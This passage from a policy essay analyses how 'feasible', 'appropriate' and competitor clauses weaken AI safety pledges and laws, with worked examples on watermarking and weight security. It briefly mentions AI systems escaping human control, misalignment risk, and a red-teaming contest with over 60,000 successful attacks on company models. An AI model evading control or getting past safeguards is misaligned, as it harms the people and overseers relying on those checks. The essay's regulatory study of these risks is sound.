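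In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which used a more traditional test, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to take "reasonable care" to avoid an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties. "Reasonable care" comes from negligence law. Fraser and Bello y Villarino explain that common-law courts consider how likely and severe the harm was, what precautions would have cost, and how much they would have reduced the usefulness of the activity. Courts would therefore have weighed cost, but a developer would not have had to show that a precaution's cost was grossly disproportionate to its benefit. They would have judged the developer against what a reasonable developer would do, not only against its own promises.

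By contrast, the laws that did pass (California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315) mainly require large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. This puts the feasibility qualifier in the company's framework instead of the statute. If a company commits in its framework to "appropriate" safeguards before release, the authority has to enforce that word as the company wrote it.

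It is far easier for an official to check whether a company ran the tests it promised than to decide what a reasonable developer would have done with a technology that few people understand. But a company can limit its legal exposure by promising little, while one that makes a precise promise takes on a risk that its vaguer competitors avoid. The Ninth Circuit objected to a similar arrangement in which towns wrote their own storm-sewer programmes. Publication at least lets outsiders see when a company's framework is weak, which the sewer rule did not ensure.

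### Can anyone calculate ALARP for a frontier model?

ALARP might fill these gaps with a general duty, but the calculation requires estimating the probability of harm, and mature industries have much better evidence for this than AI developers do. Koessler and colleagues cite the American aviation limit, under which failures that prevent a safe landing should occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Nobody has comparable records for AI systems that help terrorists or escape human control.

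Researchers have begun to build estimates without such records. Ziosi and colleagues describe a method that splits a scenario into steps, estimates each from tests and expert judgement, and then combines the results. Other researchers have applied it to nine kinds of cyberattack. It is likely to work best for cyberattacks because they happen often enough for researchers to check part of the model against actual events, which they cannot do for loss of control.

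The calculation is also easier for a model with a narrower task. *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (2025) proposes a quantitative test for complex models in safety-critical engineering, where an assessor can compare the expected harm from a model's mistakes with that from alternative approaches. This comparison is harder for a general-purpose model, which has no single task and no obvious alternative.

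The size of the possible harm causes a different problem. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note that if a model had even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity would appear to be infinite. They think ALARP eases this difficulty because whoever is responsible for the risk may deploy the model once the cost of reducing the risk further would be grossly disproportionate. But even a tiny share of an infinite harm is infinite, so no cost could be disproportionate to removing it unless someone first puts a finite value on the catastrophe.

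One could use HSE's current figure of £2,264,000 for a fatal injury. For 8 billion people, and ignoring future generations, the total is about £18 quadrillion. With a disproportion factor of ten, the most a developer would have to spend on a safeguard is:

| Cut in the chance of human extinction | Maximum spend |
|---|---|
| 1 in a trillion | £181,000 |
| 1 in a billion | £181 million |
| 1 in a million | £181 billion |

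The amounts are finite, but they range from a junior engineer's salary and overheads to more than almost any company could pay. Developers cannot tell from the available evidence which row applies to a particular safeguard, so their estimates could be wrong by a factor of a million, whereas HSE worries about errors of a factor of ten.

A regulator could avoid part of this problem by setting a ceiling on risk that no argument about cost can override, as HSE does for unacceptable risks. Someone would still have to find out whether a model exceeded it. Koessler and colleagues therefore suggest using risk limits mainly to choose capability thresholds, which developers can test models against. But Ziosi and colleagues point out that capabilities are only a proxy for risk, because the same model is more dangerous when more people want to misuse it.

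### ALARP without the arithmetic

British inspectors can rely on good practice instead of doing the calculation, but frontier AI has little good practice to rely on. Feakins and colleagues observe that engineers in other industries derive safety requirements from regulations and standards that frontier AI does not yet have. Many safeguards are also very fragile. In one public competition that Ziosi and colleagues mention, participants carried out more than 60,000 successful attacks on models from seven companies, including Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI.

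When good practice is missing, HSE still asks what more the operator could do and why it has not done it. A developer can answer both questions without knowing the probability of a catastrophe. Feakins and colleagues illustrate a possible answer for chemical and biological weapons. In their example, the developer cannot remove every dangerous fact from its training data, so it trains the model to refuse harmful requests. Because that training is imperfect, the developer adds another layer of safety training and records who accepted the remaining risk.

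Such answers belong in a safety case, as they do at nuclear plants and offshore platforms. Feakins and colleagues criticise most existing AI safety cases for starting too late. Developers use them to argue that a model is safe to release because tests found nothing wrong with it, whereas an aircraft's safety case also rests on the precautions its makers took at every stage. The difference matters a great deal for ALARP because filtering the training data is no longer cheap once a model is finished, and a developer that first considers it then can truthfully say that the best safeguard has become too expensive.

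Ziosi and colleagues doubt that safety cases suit a technology as unsettled as AI. Engineers designed them for mature systems, and a safety case cannot cover a danger that nobody has thought of, so a well-written one may create false confidence. Feakins and colleagues accept that a poor safety case is just "paper safety", but they propose recording risks and decisions throughout development as the remedy. These records would improve the evidence, though they would still miss dangers that nobody had thought of. They would also give a regulator a dated list of the safeguards that the developer considered and rejected, with its reasons, which the regulator could compare with what other developers did at the time.

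## Company safety pledges that depend on feasibility or on competitors

In their published safety frameworks for handling the most severe risks, some AI developers already compare their safeguards with those of their rivals and have reserved the right to do less if a rival does less.

### What the companies promised in Seoul

In May 2024, sixteen companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Each promised to publish a framework and set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model "at all" if it could not keep the risk below those thresholds. This last promise has no feasibility qualifier, so a company that cannot find a good enough safeguard has to stop, as under the German nuclear standard.

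But each company sets its own thresholds. Signatories need to consider outside evaluations only "as appropriate", and may withhold information if publishing it would reveal commercial secrets to a degree "disproportionate to the societal benefit". What the promise requires therefore depends on each company's framework. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies that had published one.

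### Qualifiers in three current frameworks

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from April 2025, but *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was revising it. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 in April.

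Anthropic limits some promises to what is technically possible. It expects to keep meeting its own standard against misuse of its models for chemical and biological weapons, but says it "cannot make guarantees" while attackers adapt. This reservation is fair, and the EU's marking duty needs a qualifier for the same reason.

Google relies more on proportionality. Google DeepMind (2025), the company's AI laboratory, says its framework addresses risks "in proportion to their severity". Rijo (2026) reports in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* that version 3.1 added a lower tier for significant but not severe harm, where Google applies safeguards proportionately. ALARP also ties effort to risk, but HSE publishes disproportion factors that an outsider can use to check the result.

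OpenAI's main test is whether its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* found the 2025 version better organised than the old one, but objected that it "isn't much of a commitment" because it generally did not state how sure OpenAI had to be that a safeguard worked. A filter that stops 90% of dangerous requests and one that stops 99.9% could both count as sufficient.

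### Feasible, but not alone

A competitor clause lets a company relax a safeguard, or go ahead when it would otherwise wait, because of what a rival has done. It is a kind of feasibility qualifier. The company could take the measure, but argues that acting alone is not feasible because a careless rival would overtake it or cause the harm anyway.

OpenAI's clause lets the company lower its requirements if another developer releases a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm this, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and publicly announce the change. Its safeguards must also remain more protective than the other developer's.

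These conditions prevent OpenAI from weakening its safeguards without saying so, but the last one compares OpenAI with the least careful developer. Suppose OpenAI blocks 95% of dangerous requests and a rival blocks 20%. OpenAI could drop to 30% and still be more protective than the rival, and only its own assessment of the overall risk could stop it.

Anthropic's promises to delay depend instead on the state of the competition. The first two rows of the table concern "highly capable" models, which are roughly those that could replace Anthropic's whole research staff or that sharply accelerate AI progress.

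| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clearly no rival is close | Delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained |
| Every rival that has such a model, or soon will, can make a strong safety argument | Delay as needed until its own safety matches theirs |
| A rival has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | "Significant effort" to match it, but not necessarily a delay |
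| Rivals are close, and at least one is careless | No promise to delay, though Anthropic would "strongly consider" a pause |

The second promise applies only if all the relevant competitors are careful, so a single careless one releases Anthropic from it. If several companies stay close together, the last row may well describe the usual situation.

The third row has its own cost test. If a safeguard costs a rival $10 million but would cost Anthropic $30 million, Anthropic has not promised to try to match it, however much risk it would remove. A British employer would have to compare the $30 million with the risk, not with the rival's $10 million.

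A competitor clause can compare a firm with the worst performer in its industry, whereas other laws compare it with a typical or well-performing one.

### The companies' reasons

Anthropic describes a collective action problem in which one developer pauses to add safeguards while others continue. The developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and influence the industry. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen".

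OpenAI justifies its clause differently, arguing that a rival's unsafe release limits how much risk OpenAI's own safeguards can remove. Google likewise holds that its security measures provide their full benefit only if the rest of the industry adopts them. On slowing development, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for collective action by the leading laboratories, combined with government measures that change their incentives.

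These arguments are more convincing for some safety measures than for others. A company that stopped all development for two years could well lose its position, but one that filters questions about nerve agents probably would not. Monitoring is in between. Constantin reported a computing overhead of about 20% for OpenAI's new monitoring of its models, which is a real disadvantage against a rival that does not monitor, but hardly enough to make a company lose its position.

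The companies have also acted on their own. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that no incident had forced the decision and that the company's shares rose about 7% when the market opened. In September, Google had withheld its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the general public, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

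In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced Anthropic's delay and also called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". The two positions are compatible, since a leading company may be able to absorb a six-week delay but not an open-ended pause. One morning's share price is also weak evidence of what investors would tolerate. Still, a company that has delayed once without waiting for its rivals can no longer say that every delay requires their agreement.

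### How firm promises became conditional

Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had earlier said it would not release any model with more than a "medium risk". Since April 2025, OpenAI has allowed itself to release a model with "high" capabilities if the safeguards are sufficient. The old rule already measured risk after safeguards, so this change is smaller than it sounds. The competitor clause was the larger change. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presented the revision as focusing more sharply on the most important risks and strengthening the requirements for minimising them.

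Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, described a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. That version took effect on 14 May 2025, and its only revision was to exclude sophisticated insiders, such as employees with the skill to steal a model, from the threats that one level of security had to withstand. Anthropic said that too few employees could steal a model to affect the risk much. Eight days after narrowing this requirement, it applied that level of security to a model for the first time.

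The second change was version 3.0, dated 24 February 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic had originally committed to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic "cannot commit to following" those recommendations "unilaterally". Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that this broke promises that people had relied on when making important decisions.

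A footnote to the old promise already allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones. Version 3.0 made this exception the general rule.

In exchange, Anthropic now publishes a roadmap of dated goals, which it calls public goals rather than "hard commitments". One goal was to build an internal method of finding ways around its weapons filters that would do at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that Anthropic met this goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. Anthropic assessed its own success, but the goal is easier to check than a binding promise of "sufficient" safeguards because it specified a measurable result and a date.

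Google's latest revision mostly did the opposite. According to Rijo, version 3.1 raised the recommended security level for models with dangerous capabilities in weapons, cyber or manipulation, although the higher level is still only a recommendation.

### Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

Competitor clauses depend on marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond a chosen baseline. The choice of baseline can decide the result. In an invented example, the yearly chance of a major attack is 1% in a world without generative AI and 2% with the AI models of 2023. A rival then releases a poorly guarded model, which raises the chance to 5%. A second company has a similar model with equally weak safeguards. Releasing it would raise the chance from 2% to 5% if the rival's model did not exist, but only from 5% to 6% given that it does.

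| Baseline | Without the second model | With it | Marginal risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No generative AI | 1% | 5% | 4 points |
| AI models of 2023 | 2% | 5% | 3 points |
| Everything now available, including the rival's model | 5% | 6% | 1 point |

If the second company accepts up to two points of marginal risk, it must improve its safeguards under either of the first two baselines but may release the model as it is under the third.

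The rival can then make the same calculation. Withdrawing either model alone would lower the chance of an attack only from 6% to 5%, so each company can truthfully call its own contribution small. Withdrawing both would lower it to 2%, and two of those four percentage points appear in neither company's analysis. The judgment on the Maritsa East 2 power station rules out this reasoning for pollution that breaches the EU's air quality limits.

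The companies use fixed baselines to decide whether a model is dangerous. To judge how much a model helps an attacker, Google compares it with a world without generative AI, OpenAI with the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic, for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons, with the best AI models of 2023. Their competitor clauses let them take the current market into account when they decide what to do about the danger. A company can therefore judge a model dangerous against its fixed baseline and still sell it with weaker safeguards under its competitor clause.

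The models already on the market are sometimes the right baseline for judging a safeguard. If anyone can download an equally capable model and run it at home, nobody can recall that model, and a filter on another company's model protects few people. But if a competitor runs its model on its own servers, it could add a filter at any time, and a company that had weakened its own safeguards in response would have done so because of a temporary problem.

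Anthropic has added some checks on its own use of the marginal risk argument. If it relies partly on this argument to justify going ahead when the industry's overall risk is high, it must publish how its safeguards compare with its competitors' and what it has done to encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the board and the trust that helps oversee the company must both approve the risk report. Anthropic has also promised to acknowledge when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if its marginal contribution is small. These checks make the reasoning visible, but all the required approvers are part of Anthropic's own governance.

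### How scorers treat qualified pledges

Researchers who score companies on their promises must decide how to treat words such as "appropriate". In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani turned eight White House commitments into a detailed rubric and gave credit only for conduct that companies had publicly disclosed. The sixteen companies averaged a little over half, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83%. Eleven companies scored zero on securing model weights, the files that contain a trained model.

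Under this method, a vague promise does not excuse inaction, but a zero shows only that outsiders have no evidence of good security. The company may have poor security, or it may have good security that it keeps secret.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored the text of companies' promises, so one developer lost many marks for vague wording. The twelve frameworks scored between 8% and 35%, while a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have reached 52%. Every company could therefore have promised much more by adopting measures from other companies' frameworks. A good score shows only that a framework is well written, and someone still has to check whether the company follows it.

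### What can make a pledge enforceable

State laws on frontier AI, such as California's SB 53, require large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. The companies have responded by writing separate documents to comply with these laws. Anthropic addresses the requirements of SB 53 in "separate compliance frameworks", according to a footnote in its policy. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework for the Californian and European rules in May, and explained that its Preparedness Framework includes internal practices beyond what the law requires. A state may therefore be able to enforce the document written for compliance but not the company's more ambitious policy. SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. This prohibition could cover both documents, but it exempts statements that were reasonable and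 made in good faith.

In an early dispute over wording, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI in February 2026 of breaking the Californian law by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without the safeguards against misalignment that its framework required. OpenAI denied this, saying that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also act on their own for long periods. A company that writes its own safety rule can therefore also be the first to interpret it, even after the company has been accused of breaking it.

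Consumer law offers a second route, because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive statements that matter to consumers, and a qualifier is not a complete defence. In 2014, the messaging company Snapchat settled an FTC complaint over its promise of "reasonable" security and its claim that messages disappeared. The FTC could show that the company had protected a feature so poorly that attackers collected 4.6 million usernames and phone numbers. The FTC would find it harder to show that people choose a chatbot because of its maker's policy on biological weapons.

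Investors may have a better claim, at least against Anthropic, whose shares began trading in November 2026. After an explosion killed 29 miners at a Massey Energy coal mine in 2010, shareholders sued over the company's statements about its safety record, and the case settled for $265 million. But in *Singh v. Cigna* (2019), a federal appeals court rejected a suit over a health insurer's general assurances about its compliance efforts, because no reasonable investor would have relied on them. Securities law gives companies another reason to keep their pledges vague. Even a successful suit would compensate shareholders for a fall in the share price, not the people a model has harmed.

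A broken pledge may also help those people in an ordinary negligence case. It makes it hard for the company to argue that nobody could have taken the precaution, though it does not prove that the company was careless. Amodei wants such cases to remain possible. He argues that compliance with AI legislation should not protect companies from liability, in a passage that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes with approval in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

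All these routes share the weakness that a company can usually change its framework before breaking it. Anthropic's board can approve a new version in consultation with the trust, and the company only has to publish it by the day it takes effect. A contract can prevent this. A pledge on a website is not normally a contract, because nobody has given anything in return for it, but a government or a large customer can write a particular version into its purchase agreement. If a customer had done so with version 2.2 in 2025, Anthropic would have needed that customer's consent to replace it in February 2026.

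## How feasibility qualifiers in AI commitments should be read and enforced

Even a customer that has written a safety pledge into its contract may end up arguing with the developer about what "feasible" or "appropriate" means. No court seems to have settled on a general way to read such words in AI commitments. Older safety law offers the material for one, and a sensible default would have five parts:

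1. Feasible means feasible for a competent firm that makes the same kind of product. A firm that can do better must do better.
2. Cost counts only if the text mentions it or uses a word that implies it, such as "reasonable".
3. Every claim of infeasibility carries a date, and the firm must look at it again after a set period.
4. The firm that claims infeasibility has to prove it.
5. The firm gives its reasons in writing, before it acts, to someone who can reject them.

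This is a proposal, not existing law, and it would give way wherever a statute or the pledge itself clearly says otherwise.

### The case for each part

The European Commission already ignores a provider's own resources when it decides whether marking is technically feasible. A start-up therefore has to meet the same standard as Google. This is reasonable because an unmarked picture deceives people just as well if a small company made it, and a small company can often buy marking tools that it cannot build. The single standard may favour large companies, but the law can allow for size in the fine, the paperwork or the time for compliance. The UK government's principles for nuclear sites separate compliance from enforcement, so a regulator may find that an operator is not fully compliant and still decide against enforcement.

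A rule that firms with better methods must use them follows the *Baker* judgment on factory noise. The rule also discourages firms from inventing better methods, so it would work only alongside some reward for disclosure.

The Cotton Dust case is the precedent for reading "feasible" without weighing costs against benefits. The best objection, from Fraser and Bello y Villarino, is that a duty with no cost limit never ends, so firms will weigh costs anyway and hide it. This is a real danger, but the duty would still have other limits. A developer can refuse a safeguard that would make its model more dangerous in some other way, and EU courts can still apply proportionality. If legislators find the result too strict, they can mention cost in the text, as they did in Article 50(2) of the AI Act. The objection is weakest for a company's own pledge, because the company chose the words. Courts often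 read an ambiguous contract term against the party that drafted it, and the same approach would suit a safety framework.

Where the text allows cost to be considered, that cost should be weighed against the harm the measure prevents, not against the firm's budget. Someone also has to decide how disproportionate the cost must be to excuse a company from taking the measure. Even rough published factors, like HSE's, would be better than leaving each company to choose its own.

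Claims of infeasibility should be dated because they can become outdated. The EU's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) has frontier developers who sign it reassess their safety frameworks at least every 12 months, and sooner after certain serious incidents. The same interval would suit most claims of infeasibility. Reviewing a claim takes much less work than rebuilding a system, and a firm that finds a better method should get time to introduce it. This should address the objection firms may raise that they cannot plan if the standard keeps changing. An authority judging past conduct should still consider what was feasible at the time.

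The burden of proof follows section 40 of the British 1974 act, which places it on the accused. Courts have defended this rule because the accused firm knows best what it could have done, and that reason is even stronger for a frontier developer. A critic might reply that nobody can prove a negative, since an official can always ask about another watermark, however many the company has tested.

To enforce a feasibility qualifier, the authority should first have to name a measure that another firm uses or sells, or that a published test supports. The company should then have to show why that measure would not work in its own product. For frontier models, outsiders may not know enough to name a measure, so the developer should go first by listing the measures it considered and rejected.

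Written reasons would show whether a company had considered the question at all, which the Coal Board in *Edwards* had not. Frontier developers that sign the EU code already have to record much of this. Their report on each model must explain why its risks are acceptable and describe the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. The AI Office normally receives the report, without commercial redactions, by the time the model goes on the market.

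Written reasons can become what Feakins and colleagues call paper safety, in which a document serves only to rubber-stamp a decision. They are of little use unless the person who reads them can reject the decision. Trade secrets are a smaller obstacle to disclosure, since a regulator can read the full version while the public gets a summary.

### A small image service

A hypothetical company has 12 employees and a yearly turnover of €1.5 million. Its image generator, built on an open model, makes 3 million pictures a year. The company attaches signed metadata to them but says it cannot feasibly add a robust watermark. It has no watermarking expert, and a consultancy has quoted €400,000 to develop a watermark.

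The missing expert is irrelevant under an objective comparator, and the €400,000 is the price of the wrong measure. The European Commission lets a provider rely on a compliant marking solution from its model supplier or another firm. Bontcheva and colleagues, in the EU's code on marking, also let it rely on the supplier's test results. The authority would therefore name an open-source watermark that similar services use. Suppose that this costs €15,000 to install, €12,000 a year for a detector, and a twentieth of a cent per picture:

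three-year cost = €15,000 + 3 × (€12,000 + €1,500) = €55,500

That is about 0.6 cents for each of the 9 million pictures. If a robust mark is worth one cent per picture to society, the company cannot argue that it costs too much.

The company's tests may still support part of its claim. Perhaps 95% of watermarks survive a screenshot but only 30% survive a deliberate attempt to remove them, and no available watermark does much better. The company must then install the watermark, but it has a good defence when determined attackers remove it. It would record the dated results and test again a year later.

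A service that makes only 100,000 pictures a year is a harder case. Its three-year cost is about €51,000, or 17 cents per picture. If the model's supplier offers a free detector, the cost falls to 5 cents, which is still five times the one-cent benefit. The Commission's guidelines would not exempt this service, but the Act's wording about cost is broader, so on the default reading the service has a respectable defence. The authority could best answer that a generator known for unmarked pictures would attract people who want to deceive, so each mark would be worth more than a cent.

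The maximum fine for the larger service is 3% of turnover, or €45,000, which is less than the watermark would cost over three years. A company that feared only a single fine might prefer paying it to adding the watermark, so an order to correct or withdraw the system would matter more than the fine.

### A frontier developer

Suppose a developer's framework promises extra security before it releases any model above a certain capability level. Every data centre that holds the model's weights must have hardware that limits how fast data can leave, so that a thief cannot quickly copy the whole model. One such model is due for release on 1 March. Four of the ten data centres have the hardware, and the other six will not all have it until 1 August. The developer says the measure is "not feasible before release" and plans to release the model anyway.

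This is true only because the developer has fixed the date and scale of the release. The measure is already in place at four sites and will be feasible everywhere by August. Since the promise does not mention cost, the developer may either delay the release or start with the four protected data centres and add the others as they become ready. It must also keep the weights out of the unprotected data centres, because a thief can steal a model even before its release.

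Suppose instead that the framework promised the hardware "where reasonably practicable". The developer expects to earn $200 million a month at full capacity. It puts the chance of theft at 2% a year without the hardware and 0.5% with it, and the harm from a theft at $50 billion. Releasing everywhere in March would add five months of extra risk:

expected harm = 1.5% × 5/12 × $50 billion ≈ $313 million

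| Option | Revenue lost | Loss divided by harm avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Four data centres, with the others joining evenly until August | About $300 million | Just under 1 |
| Four data centres only until August | $600 million | 1.9 |
| No release until August | $1 billion | 3.2 |

Even an ordinary cost-benefit test would require the gradual release. If the six remaining sites could only join together in August, the developer could refuse under an ordinary test but not under ALARP with a disproportion factor of two. These results depend on a guess about the chance of theft. If the true chance is a tenth of the estimate, the gradual release costs nearly ten times the harm it avoids. A promise that leaves out cost avoids that argument, which is one reason to hold the developer to the promise as written.

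The developer might offer a substitute. Under the EU code, a signatory that departs from a listed security measure must adopt an alternative that achieves the same objective and justify it to the AI Office. The same rule would be fair for a pledge. The code also lets developers introduce security in stages as a model's capabilities grow, but that does not cover security that arrives five months after the model that needs it. The result would be different if anyone could already download a more capable model, because the code then drops its security requirements on the grounds that a theft would add little risk.

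Finally, the developer could rewrite its framework in February. If it already knew it would miss the deadline, the authority should treat the new wording as a claim of infeasibility and ask for the same proof.

### Three ways to set the standard

In both cases, the answer depended on knowing which safeguards exist and how well they work. A regulator could collect that knowledge in a reference document, require each company to provide it, or set fixed limits that make some of it unnecessary.

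The EU's code on marking already has some features of a BREF, the type of reference document the EU uses for industrial pollution. The code went through three rounds of consultation. Like a BREF, it lists techniques, notes where they do not work, and accepts a substitute that performs as well. But it lacks figures from working products, comparable to the emission data behind a BREF's ranges.

The code offers some ways to fill this gap. It plans a task force whose work would include public benchmarks and reference datasets, and it mentions a possible EU repository of technologies that the AI Office and the member states' AI Board have found compliant. If the task force published how well each provider's marks survived the same ten alterations, the code would come close to a BREF.

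It would also have to keep up with the technology. The experts wrote the code in about nine months, and the AI Office will review it at least every two years, while the target for a BREF is eight years. Even two years is a long time in this field. OpenAI had no watermark for its pictures in April 2026, but by October it had announced watermarks for pictures, audio and text. The AI Office could leave the list of techniques to the two-year review and update the performance figures every six months.

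A reference document for frontier safety would be harder to write than one for cement. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024), a catalogue for general-purpose AI, may be the closest equivalent. It labels some measures as experimental, much as a BREF separates emerging techniques from available ones. But perhaps a dozen companies build frontier models, far fewer than the number of cement plants, so readers might be able to tell which company even anonymous figures came from. Publishing a weakness would also help attackers.

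Case-by-case justification, modelled on ALARP, suits frontier developers better because there are few of them and their models differ. A regulator could assign a team to each developer, but not to every image app. But the method is slow to produce certainty. After decades of practice, nuclear operators still told the UK government that they found it hard to know how much evidence was enough.

Feakins and colleagues reject a proposal to turn safety cases into fixed standards, because they value arguments specific to a particular system. HSE's experience suggests a compromise, since its inspectors start from good practice but let a firm use a different approach if it is equally safe.

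The choice of test also affects which arguments a developer can use to defend its decisions. According to the UK government, a judgment about the best available techniques at a British nuclear site can include wider social and economic factors, while ALARP counts only the risk and sacrifice in the operator's own business. A developer that wants to argue that its AI model will help cure diseases would therefore prefer the best available techniques test.

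A company held to a fixed limit on risk cannot plead that meeting it was infeasible. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) proposes that developers set a maximum level of risk and translate it into measurable indicators. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* calls on companies to state the most risk they will accept in each area, ideally as a probability and a severity. It argues that every company operates with some tolerance for risk, whether or not it states one. But a company that sets its own limit can also raise it. Ziosi and colleagues point out that in American aviation, by contrast, the regulator sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents.

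No regulator can yet measure the chance of an AI catastrophe well enough to enforce a numerical limit on it directly. Regulators could instead set fixed requirements that they can test. For example, a provider's detector might have to recognise at least 98% of the provider's own unedited pictures, and a developer might have to keep the weights of its most capable models only on servers with certain protections. A requirement that is too lenient does little harm if the ordinary duty still applies beyond it, but one that is too strict may force the regulator to back down, as California did over electric cars.

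*From Principles to Rules* (2024) describes a trade-off between specific rules, which give certainty but quickly go out of date, and principles, which adapt but take more resources to enforce. It assesses nine frontier safety practices separately, which seems the right approach to feasibility qualifiers too. Marking needs a reference document with tested figures, because many providers face the same question. New safeguards for frontier models need case-by-case justification. Fixed limits should cover the few failures that are intolerable and easy to test for.

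### Making it pay to disclose

Any of these designs can run into the ratchet effect. Samwald and colleagues recognise that a more efficient method with equal or better safety results merits "consideration for wider adoption". That is sensible, but it also gives an inventor reason to think its advantage may not last.

A short delay could be enough to change the inventor's mind. Consider again the firm that can halve its emissions for £5 million per period and earns £8 million from customers as long as its rivals do not do the same. Now suppose the regulator promises to wait for a fraction x of the next period before it makes the method compulsory. With £1 in the next period worth 90p today, the firm's gain from disclosure is:

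£3m + 0.9 × (£3m × x − £5m × (1 − x)) = £7.2m × x − £1.5m

Disclosure becomes worthwhile once x exceeds about 0.21. If a period is the two years between reviews of the marking code, the regulator has to wait only about five months. The public goes without the wider benefit during the wait, but without the wait it might not get the method at all. In return, the firm would have to publish or license the method. Faster approval would be a worse reward, because firms might then add useless safeguards to please the regulator, as some British nuclear operators seem to have done.

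Independent tests can also discourage secrecy by making it more likely that a hidden method will be discovered. In the same example, secrecy is no longer worthwhile once the chance that the method becomes known anyway exceeds one in three, so a public laboratory would not have to discover everything. It could test products on sale and check whether a safeguard from one works in another. Bontcheva and colleagues encourage signatories to contribute to public benchmarks and joint attack exercises. But companies that help to write a test have a reason to make it easy, so someone else should have the final say over it.

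Fixed review dates keep a standard from becoming outdated, although a firm may hold back an improvement until just after the review. The authority can make this harder by collecting data at unannounced times and checking what independent suppliers sell. A review should also be able to lower the standard by removing a safeguard that turns out to do nothing, even if every company has it.

### Evaluators inside the companies

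Tests of products on sale cannot find a tool that a company has built but not released, but someone inside the company might. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from the nonprofit METR had begun to receive employee-like access. The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices and use its internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). In *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), OpenAI argued that outside assessments protect against blind spots. A year later, in November 2026, it announced agreements with four embedded assessors. The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

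Earlier evaluators had weaker terms. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published results. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, though it made no redactions.

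The new access soon led to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of mid-July were low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

However, outsiders can check little of the reasoning. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still share its main conclusions about risk and disclose that they depended on redacted material. Anthropic said the confidential details it removed might help rival developers move faster. That concern is legitimate, but it could also justify withholding much of the evidence about whether a safeguard is feasible. For instance, a cheaper way to monitor a model might save a rival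 money too. The public might then learn that METR doubted a claim of infeasibility without learning why, and no other company could copy the method.

Embedded evaluators also cannot order a company to do anything, and they are there at its invitation. Access alone is not enough. EconoTimes quotes Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, as saying that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter too.

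These evaluators would be a better check on feasibility if their agreements gave them that task. When the company said a safeguard was not feasible, they would look for unreleased tools, internal tests and rejected plans that suggested otherwise, and report to a regulator without redactions. The EU code requires part of this, since developers must give the AI Office evaluators' available reports as far as confidentiality allows. An evaluator with this task at OpenAI in 2023 could have told a regulator about the company's text watermark a year before a newspaper reported it.
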